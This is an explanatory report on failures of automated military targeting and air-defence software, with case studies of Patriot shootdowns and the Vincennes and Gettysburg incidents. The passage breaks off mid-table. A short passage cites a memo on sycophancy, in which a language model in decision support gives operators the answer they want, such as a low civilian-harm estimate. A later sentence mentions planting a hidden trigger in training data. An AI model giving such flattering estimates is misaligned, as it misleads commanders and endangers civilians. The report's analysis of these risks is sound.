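# Failures in automated military decision systems that are hard to prevent, compared with failures in civilian safety-critical systems

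## What automated military decision systems do and how they can fail

An automated military decision system is software that identifies, ranks, recommends or engages targets, or warns of attack, with or without a person approving each step. Navies and armies have used such software in air defence for decades, and nuclear powers use it to watch for missile launches. Its role in choosing targets on land is growing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that gives artificial intelligence a larger role in designating targets, according to internal documents that Bloomberg had seen, as reported in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). Two months later, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool built on AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a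 task on their own.

Airliners and driverless cars also depend on software whose errors can kill. Their makers design against weather, wear and human mistakes. Makers of military systems must also design against an enemy who studies the system and tries to make it fail.

### One engagement from detection to damage assessment

US forces divide an attack on a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sequence is colloquially called the "kill chain", according to The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a reference page for soldiers. The wording of the first four steps goes back to a 1996 speech in which the head of the US Air Force predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's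 *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

Suppose an army is looking for rocket launchers hidden near a town. A drone flies over the woods and sends back video. A vision program searches each frame for patterns it learned from earlier pictures and draws a box around anything that resembles a vehicle. Analysts cannot watch all the video from every drone, so the program's boxes largely determine which parts they watch.

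One box holds a truck under a camouflage net. The software labels it "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.87, and another program searches radio intercepts from the same area, a satellite picture and residents' posts about army traffic for supporting evidence. Software also works out the coordinates and joins successive sightings into a single track, so that the truck keeps the same number on the screen when it passes behind trees. If the target were an aircraft, the crew could also check it with identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that queries an aircraft by radio and recognises it as friendly from the coded reply. A missing reply is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment wouldn't reply either.

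The software then makes recommendations. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on the US military by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches how this stage might work. The software presents a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, and the software pairs available aircraft with suitable munitions. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only what is already in the area. The only munition available there has a larger blast radius, so the software recalculates the civilian harm.

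A commander and a military lawyer now weigh the chance that the launcher escapes against the added risk to the town. They make the decision, but programs produced almost every figure they see. If they approve the strike, guidance software steers the munition to the coordinates, or to whatever the munition's sensor matches with the stored image of the truck. Afterwards another drone films the site, and an analyst or a program compares the pictures and records the truck as destroyed, damaged or missed. That record goes into the database used to produce the next ranked list. If the "launcher" was a wooden decoy and is recorded as destroyed, the database will undercount the enemy's launchers by one.

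An incoming missile may leave less than a minute for the same steps. Some air defence systems therefore have a mode in which the software fires unless the crew stops it.

### Written rules, trained models and language models

Much of the older software follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. A rule might classify an object as a threat if it approaches faster than a certain speed, below a certain height and without an IFF reply. When the result is wrong, an engineer can usually find the line of code that caused it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the first decision support programs, in the 1970s, as largely intricate trees of such rules.

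In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the right answers, instead of writing the rules by hand. They therefore can't point to a single line of code that explains why the program mistook a truck for a launcher, and how well the program works depends heavily on the examples. The recognition algorithm in the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals 3.7 to 9.25 hours of film, and question whether that is enough for a weapon. The comparison is rough because, as they acknowledge, the developers probably chose still images carefully, and a varied set of stills is more useful for training than the same number of consecutive film frames. The images need to cover the weather, terrain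 and disguises that the missile will encounter, and the number of frames doesn't show whether they do.

Language models are machine-learned programs that produce text. Armed forces can use them to summarize reports, answer analysts' questions and draft courses of action. According to a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of Palantir's Maven Smart System. A language model's wrong summaries read as fluently as its correct ones. The memo also lists failures that it calls "qualitatively distinct from conventional software defects". One is sycophancy, in which the model gives operators the answer they seem to want, such as a low estimate of civilian harm. Researchers have observed these failures in experiments with leading models, and the memo plausibly infers that they could also occur in military operations.

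A single product may contain all of this. Palantir says its MetaConstellation combines vision models, language processing and alerts triggered by rules the user sets. Attributing a failure to "the AI" is therefore not specific enough, because the repair depends on which part went wrong.

### Advice and autonomous fire

A decision support system gives people analyses or recommendations, and they make the decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The distinction doesn't depend on how new the software is. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that it already fit the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

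Some weapons fall between the two and do part of the work alone. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can act by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The same machine can move from one category to another depending on its orders. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. The categories may change again, since the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days in 2026 to review and update the directive. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) announced that 128 states had agreed in September 2026 on the basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

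People disagree about how much safety human approval adds. US commanders put great weight on it. One of them, in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, called the difference between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it "the critical distinction". Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the software has shaped the choice before any person is involved, and that Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision support. Ten years earlier, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) had raised a related worry in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), that a definition that looks only at what a weapon does after launch may leave out failures in the earlier targeting advice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's objection has force when the approving officer's only information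 comes from the system. Officers can catch more errors with ten minutes and a separate video feed than with twenty seconds and a single score.

### Six failure modes

A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong, described by its cause and how it leads to harm. Six failure modes recur in the cases, often several at once. The examples here are invented.

Misidentification means that the system puts an object in the wrong class. *A drone's software labels a long tube on a flatbed truck as a rocket launcher. The tube is a drainage pipe on its way to a building site.*

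With stale data, the information was right once and the world has changed since. *A target database lists a warehouse as an ammunition store on the strength of photographs four years old. The army left after the second year, and a furniture dealer now rents the building.*

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. For example, a duty officer might approve a strike because a screen rates a convoy as 94 per cent likely to be hostile, even though live video on the next monitor shows families climbing down with suitcases. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that the bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

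Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions for which engineers built or trained a system and those it meets in use. *Engineers train a tank detector on pictures of dry grassland in summer. In January it marks snow-covered haystacks as tanks and passes over the tanks parked among them.*

A common-mode failure is one fault that disables several components or units at once because they share software, data or a supplier. Suppose two radar stations watch the same valley so that each can check the other. Both load a faulty map from the same contractor, and both report a friendly patrol as intruders. If each station errs independently once in 100 cases, both err together once in 10,000. If every error comes from the shared map, both err together once in 100, so the second station catches no errors and its agreement with the first only creates false confidence.

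Harmful interaction between systems can occur when every part works as its designers intended. *One country's patrol drones switch on their radars when another aircraft comes within ten kilometres. The other country's drones treat an active radar as preparation to fire, and move in to attack.*

An enemy can deliberately cause most of these failures. Decoys cause misidentification, and new camouflage produces a distribution shift. An enemy who can tamper with the training data may plant an error that stays hidden until a particular signal appears. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, quoted by UNIDIR, lists jamming, decoys and cyberattacks as causes of failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes.

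### Complexity, tight coupling and cascades

Whether an error stays small depends largely on how the system's parts interact. In a complex system, many parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot observe directly. When something goes wrong, operators may be unable to tell which part is at fault, or may disbelieve a correct reading because it contradicts their idea of how the system works. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that there is little time to notice and stop an error. Both ideas come from the 1984 book *Normal Accidents* by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who described tight coupling as the absence of any "slack or buffer or give" between two parts. Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, but other scholars dispute this.

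A cascade is a sequence in which one error triggers further errors in other parts, units or opposing forces. In the engagement near the town, for example, the vision program labels a fuel tanker as a rocket launcher. The ranking program correctly gives launchers the highest priority, because they can fire and leave within minutes, so it moves the tanker to the top of the list and attaches a short deadline. The pairing program finds only one aircraft that can meet the deadline and proposes the heavy bomb it carries. The commander receives an urgent target and a single option, although only the vision program made a mistake and the other two worked as designed.

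The same mistake might have done no harm in a more loosely coupled system. If the ranking program had been required to wait for a second picture from another angle, an analyst could have noticed the hoses on the tanker. But if the vehicle had been a real launcher, it might have fired during the delay.

### What makes a failure hard to mitigate

An ordinary bug can be removed without making the program worse at its job. For example, if a tracking program crashes whenever two radar reports have exactly the same timestamp, an engineer can reproduce the crash, change a few lines, test the new version and send it to every unit.

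A failure is hard to mitigate when it has no known remedy, or when the known remedies would defeat the system's military purpose or create another serious failure. High cost alone does not make a failure hard to mitigate, and neither does the number of deaths, since a simple bug can kill many people and still be fixed with a patch.

Engineers have no remedy for failures they cannot test for. If a detector misses tanks in snow, they can retrain it on photographs of tanks in snow, but they have no photographs of a disguise the enemy has yet to invent. UNIDIR gives examples of other remedies that conflict with military needs. An operator could watch an autonomous weapon over a radio link and shut it down if it goes wrong, but a commander who needs surprise may order radio silence. Designers could make the weapon's behaviour more predictable, but this would also help the enemy counter it.

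Some remedies prevent one kind of failure but cause another. An air defence battery set to require stronger proof before firing will shoot down fewer friendly aircraft but let more enemy missiles through. Backup equipment can have a similar effect because, as UNIDIR points out, each added part creates new interactions, makes the system harder to understand and can lead operators to take more risks. Backups can still be worthwhile, but engineers have to count the failures a remedy adds as well as those it removes.

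Eight cases follow, six military and two civilian, each documented by an investigation, an experiment or a substantial public record. Governments keep much of the evidence on military software secret, so the cases can show how such systems fail but not how often.

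## The Patriot missile system: a clock error in 1991 and friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

The Patriot is a mobile air and missile defence system that the US Army has used since the early 1980s. Each battery has a radar, a control van and launchers, and a battalion command post coordinates several batteries. In the wars of 1991 and 2003, the Patriot's software followed hand-written rules.

On 25 February 1991, a clock error kept a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia from firing at an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers had already corrected the error, but the correction had not yet reached the battery. In 2003, other Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. These mistakes were harder to fix because changes that protected friendly aircraft could also make the system less likely to stop missiles.

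### The clock error at Dhahran

The Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to run for only a few hours in one place before moving. In the 1991 Gulf War the Army put batteries in fixed positions and left them running, sometimes for days. Their targets were Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew at about 3,750 miles per hour, more than twice the speed the designers had planned for. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traced the failure at Dhahran to the way the computer kept time.

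After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The computer then processed only the echoes from a small region around that point, called the "range gate". An object inside the gate counted as a confirmed Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer discarded the echo from the real missile and the battery did not fire.

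The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on. To make its prediction, the computer had to convert this whole number into seconds, which means multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form: its binary digits run 0.000110011001100… without end. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it dropped the rest. The errors in GAO's table match a stored value of about 0.099999905, which is too small by roughly 0.000000095. Over 100 hours the loss adds up:

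100 hours = 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated that an error of this size moved the range gate by 687 metres, which implies a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At 3,750 miles per hour the shift would be nearer 575 metres, but the Scud would still be far outside the gate. Army officials told GAO that the Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, or 137 metres, which took about 20 hours.

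The Army had a warning two weeks before the attack. US commanders had not used their portable data recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down, but Israeli commanders had used theirs. The Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama on 11 February and showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Officials there assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for that long. They wrote a correction anyway and released it on 16 February, but they never worked out how long a battery could run before it became useless. The calculation is simple because the error grows steadily, so a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours implies a shift of 50 per cent after 20 hours.

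On 21 February 1991, the Patriot Project Office warned crews about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. When the Scud struck four days later, Alpha Battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The corrected software arrived the next day, delayed because the Army needed time to arrange air and ground transport during the war. Until then, a crew that knew about the 20-hour limit could have reset the clock to zero in any quiet moment by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

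By the definition in the previous section, this failure was deadly but not hard to mitigate. Engineers could calculate the error exactly, and correcting it did not reduce the Patriot's ability to shoot down missiles.

### The British Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews had no orders to attack aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

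In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, the screen in a Patriot control van showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the object by IFF, got no reply and fired. Both men in the Tornado died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry, which found many contributing causes.

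The classification rules were broad enough to cover the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, although the battery needed to recognise only those that Iraq might have. A Tornado descending towards its airfield fitted these rules. The aircraft's encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, would have prevented the mistake if it had worked. It passed a test on the ground, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that the cockpit instruments might not show. The RAF had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but a crew could not know to follow it if they were unaware that their IFF had failed.

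All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, Mode 1. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly because its communications were so limited. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore had poor information about other aircraft in the area. The inquiry thought better information would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

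The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study by a US Army psychologist, gives the time as less than ten seconds. The British figure is better documented because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses on both sides, but the two figures may measure different intervals. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

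The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules themselves among the causes of the shootdown.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The software could still track in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch.

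On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from the Karbala area in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported one of them as an Iraqi missile, and the battalion command post entered its path as a missile track. Seconds later a battery closer to the front also reported a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to the official summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command post ordered two launches, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

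In Hawley's account of the last part, which differs from this one, electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected meeting point and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be there.

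The two accounts disagree about whether the software misread a real aircraft and whether anyone meant to fire. The public summary did not explain how operators mistook an aircraft for a faster missile. Hawley does explain it, and his team had read documents from the military inquiries, but some of those are secret, so outsiders cannot check his version. On either account, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of radar and software and were therefore open to a common-mode failure.

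If Hawley is right, the precaution that commanders took after the Tornado was shot down helped to bring down the F/A-18. In standby, an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire, and the officer who gave it either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. As a further precaution, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Warnings of a ballistic missile often leave too little time to ask permission, and Hawley says the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles after that, so the restriction caused no missed interceptions.

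### Eleven engagements among 41,000 flights

Later accounts differ on how often the Patriot fired and how many mistakes it made, partly because they count different things. The best public source is a summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The board counted eight successes and one probable success, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claimed nine successes. Batteries also fired at two friendly aircraft, which accounted for 18 per cent of the 11 total engagements. The board lists a third friendly fire incident, in which the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

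A single engagement can involve more than one launch. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews fired four of the newer PAC-3 interceptors at two Iraqi missiles, so the batteries must have launched more than 11 interceptors in all. The Defense Science Board's summary gives no total.

The 18 per cent figure can also mislead because it leaves out the friendly aircraft that the batteries did not fire at. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) during the 30-day campaign, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. A system that is wrong so rarely can still be wrong in a large share of its alarms if real targets are rare enough. The table illustrates this with hypothetical error rates, assuming that the software recognises all nine real missiles.

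| Hypothetical rate at which the software labels a friendly sortie as a missile | False missiles in 41,000 sorties | Real missiles | Share of "missile" alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |

If the software correctly identified 99.9 per cent of friendly sorties, a crew that fired at everything it labelled a missile would still shoot at 41 friendly aircraft to stop nine missiles. The true error rate may be quite different, and the two shootdowns are not enough to estimate it because crews may have recognised and ignored other false alarms.

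The calculation also ignores the fact that one attack may involve several missiles. If the nine had arrived in three salvos, crews would have faced only three real attacks, and at an error rate of one in 10,000, false attacks would have outnumbered them. A single sortie can also pass several batteries, each of which could misclassify the aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With three million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce three misclassifications of aircraft as missiles.

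The same software would deserve much more trust in a war with more enemy missiles. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, about 96 per cent of the alarms would have been real even at the worst rate in the table. The board similarly said that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but that in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

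### Why the crews trusted the software

Army psychologist John Hawley began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. He explains that in semi-automatic mode the system cannot fire until an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely.

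When the first units received the Patriot in 1984, the Army advised them not to use automatic mode. The Scuds fired in 1991 were too fast for any other mode, so crews used it. After the war, the Army was convinced that it worked, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds the Patriot had hit. Hawley argued for caution in a 1992 paper, but says he "got nowhere".

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked for help keeping crews alert. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading documents from the inquiries, interviewing people and watching crews train. They concluded that the operators had done what the Army had taught them. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but the training did not cover this. Crews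 practised fixed drills and could pass their evaluations without ever having to question what the screen showed. The Army also tended to give key posts to inexperienced people. These conditions encouraged automation bias.

Better training might not be enough. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, describe a "Catch-22" in such jobs. Designers automate a task because they think the machine will do it better than a person, then keep a person there to notice when the machine is wrong. People are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right, and the less they do by hand, the harder they find it to take over. A crew that cannot judge when to intervene adds little protection, even if it can stop the launch.

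Hawley's study was an after-the-fact review, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed. He was also judging events he believed he had predicted 11 years earlier, which may have biased his interpretation. But the Army's inquiry also criticised the "rote drills", and the Defense Science Board separately called for more operator control and for training with confusing scenarios and surprises.

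### What the Army changed and what stayed the same

After 2003, the Army added satellite radios at battalion command posts and new software to identify and classify objects. It tested a larger command centre, similar in concept to the one on the Navy's Aegis cruisers, because it no longer thought that two people in a van should decide whether to fire. It also replaced the improvised use of standby with a new setting called Weapon Safe. Under this setting, operators must explicitly approve each engagement, according to Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Instructors began to use situations like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to question the software's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong.

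The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These repairs are straightforward, but Mode 4 was a more persistent problem. It had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix it.

The same kinds of error reappeared in 2006, when the Army tested software it had written largely to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley's team took part in the test and reported that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links. The crews had completed their training courses without reaching the required standard. Yet the request to release the software mostly left these problems out.

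Hawley's explanation is partly bureaucratic. When a test exposed an equipment fault, the Army's evaluators could demand a repair plan and withhold approval until they got one. If a test showed that crews couldn't cope, the evaluators could only inform the commands in charge of training, which did not have to reply. As a result, training faults could persist from one test to the next, even though equipment faults tended to get fixed.

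In 2010 DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests, reported that the Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. In 2014 it wrote that training "remains inadequate". In 2017 Hawley found that the Army had not lengthened training substantially and still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still controlled every decision to fire.

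Hawley wants operators who can tell a large salvo of ballistic missiles from a sky full of friendly aircraft and change the degree of automation to suit. That takes years of practice, and he doubts whether even well-trained people can do it reliably. He accepts that a large salvo could overwhelm crews who insisted on checking each target, so he does not conclude that a person should approve every shot.

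Less public evidence has been available since then. DOT&E classified its April 2018 report on the next major version of the Patriot's software. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti forces had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. This does not appear to be another Patriot case, because Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a fighter jet is suspected.

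## Aegis warships: the Iran Air shootdown of 1988 and the friendly fire of December 2024

Aegis is the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It connects the long-range SPY-1 radar to computers that track many aircraft at once, consoles in the combat information centre, and the ship's missiles. Like the Patriot, it follows written rules and can fire by itself unless someone stops it, as Kahn and colleagues note. Sailors can label each radar track by hand as friend, unknown or hostile, or let the software do it based on the track's position, course, speed and IFF reply.

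Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems because the Army and the Navy ran similar machines differently. The Army taught its crews to trust the software, while the Navy preferred to leave decisions to people. Even so, Aegis cruisers have fired at the wrong aircraft. In July 1988 USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board. In December 2024 USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet and narrowly missed a second. The Vincennes's computers had the airliner's correct altitude, but the ship's crew reported a false one. On the Gettysburg, the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was faulty, but the sailors on watch thought it was working.

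### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In 1988 the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. An Iraqi jet had hit USS Stark by mistake the year before, and commanders had since told captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at a helicopter from the cruiser USS Vincennes. The Vincennes was fighting the boats when Iran Air Flight 655 left for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

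Investigators could reconstruct the flight almost second by second because the ship's tapes recorded the radar's measurements and the actions of many console operators. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the airliner stayed inside its air corridor and climbed steadily. It also sent the IFF code assigned by Iranian controllers in Mode 3, which both civilian and military aircraft use.

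About three minutes after take-off, the sailor in charge of identification saw a different reply on a separate IFF display. It was in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that Iranian F-14s had used, and the sailor announced an F-14. The reply most plausibly came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. To query a track, an operator placed a "range gate" over it, and the display showed any reply from that distance. The gate did not follow the aircraft, and the sailor left it on the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The weather that morning also let radio signals travel unusually far along the sea surface, so a reply from the airfield could have reached the ship.

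The ship's main computer never attached a Mode 2 reply to the airliner. But an operator typed "F-14" next to its symbol on the large screen, and most of the team took the identification as settled. One officer jumped up and called out that the plane might be commercial. Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, raised a hand to show that he had heard.

The Vincennes repeatedly broadcast warnings on the civilian and military distress frequencies, but their wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. The investigators thought the airline pilots were probably too busy with air traffic control to be listening. On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, operators saw the aircraft climbing and the captain judged it no threat. This was easier to judge from the Sides because the aircraft was not flying towards that ship.

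### A climb reported as a descent

The tapes and the crew's testimony disagree most sharply on altitude.

| Distance from the Vincennes (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's computer | What some of the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 feet | Altitude decreasing |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 feet | 7,800 feet and descending |
| 10 | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet and descending; 7,800 feet |

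Some of these memories are probably misplaced in time. Thirty-three seconds after the first missile hit, the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell towards the sea. At least one sailor seems to have read that altitude then and later remembered reading it before the launch.

Faulty memory does not explain everything, because the tactical information coordinator was reporting a descent before Rogers fired. The coordinator kept the others informed over a voice circuit, and his reports matched the computer until the airliner was about 15 miles away. After that he reported a falling altitude, although his console showed a rising one. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first incorrect report.

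The design of the displays made the mistake easier to make and harder to catch. Four large screens showed each aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but could not show its current altitude. Anyone who wanted the altitude had to find it among many other numbers on a small console readout, and had to remember the previous reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The investigators suggested that the coordinator had confused altitude with range, or had read out only ranges, which others heard as altitudes. Ranges of eleven, ten and nine miles would sound like a descent in thousands of feet.

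The noise and confusion in the room gave people little chance to notice. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, so the Vincennes turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks. The voice circuit worked badly because so many people were using it. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist thought that the coordinator, already certain that the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit an attack. They called this "scenario fulfillment". Their diagnosis is plausible, but they arrived after the hearings had closed and had to reason backwards from a known outcome.

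Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on one experienced officer for information about aircraft. That officer also had to handle radio reports to headquarters. He passed on the report of a descent without checking his own console, and later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers had moved him out of the ship's regular air defence post to advise from the next seat, and a less experienced officer had taken over the post, so the usual second check was also weak.

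The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone.

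Aegis did not identify what kind of aircraft it was tracking. It had recorded a climb and a Mode 3 code, and an Iranian fighter could have produced both. Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, so Kahn and colleagues overstate what it could do when they write that it identified the airliner as civilian.

The false altitude also reached the public. Crowe's first statement described an aircraft diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

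Fogarty recommended several simple repairs, including letting the large screens show altitude and making the IFF gate follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty also asked for training in which crews had to pick out attackers among airliners. But he described a problem that better screens would not solve. The Navy's weapons could hit aircraft that were too far away for its sensors to identify, and could often react before the sensors identified a target. Only crews in other aircraft, by looking, could reliably distinguish an airliner from a fighter, and the Navy did not have enough aircraft in the Gulf to keep up such patrols.

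### The Gettysburg on the night of 21 December 2024

Thirty-six years later, the cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's crew took no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen and did not properly understand when the jets would leave and return.

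The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The times below come from the Air Force Times account of the investigation. They are in Universal Time, so it was already 22 December in the Red Sea when the cruiser fired.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier launches its strike on Yemen |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, is down |
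| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders switch more of the strike jets to defending the ships |
| As the jets return | A new team takes over in the Gettysburg's combat information centre; the ship's IFF malfunctions; a helicopter landing reduces its radar coverage |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | The Gettysburg fires two missiles at two F/A-18 jets |
| Until almost 23:30 | The battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

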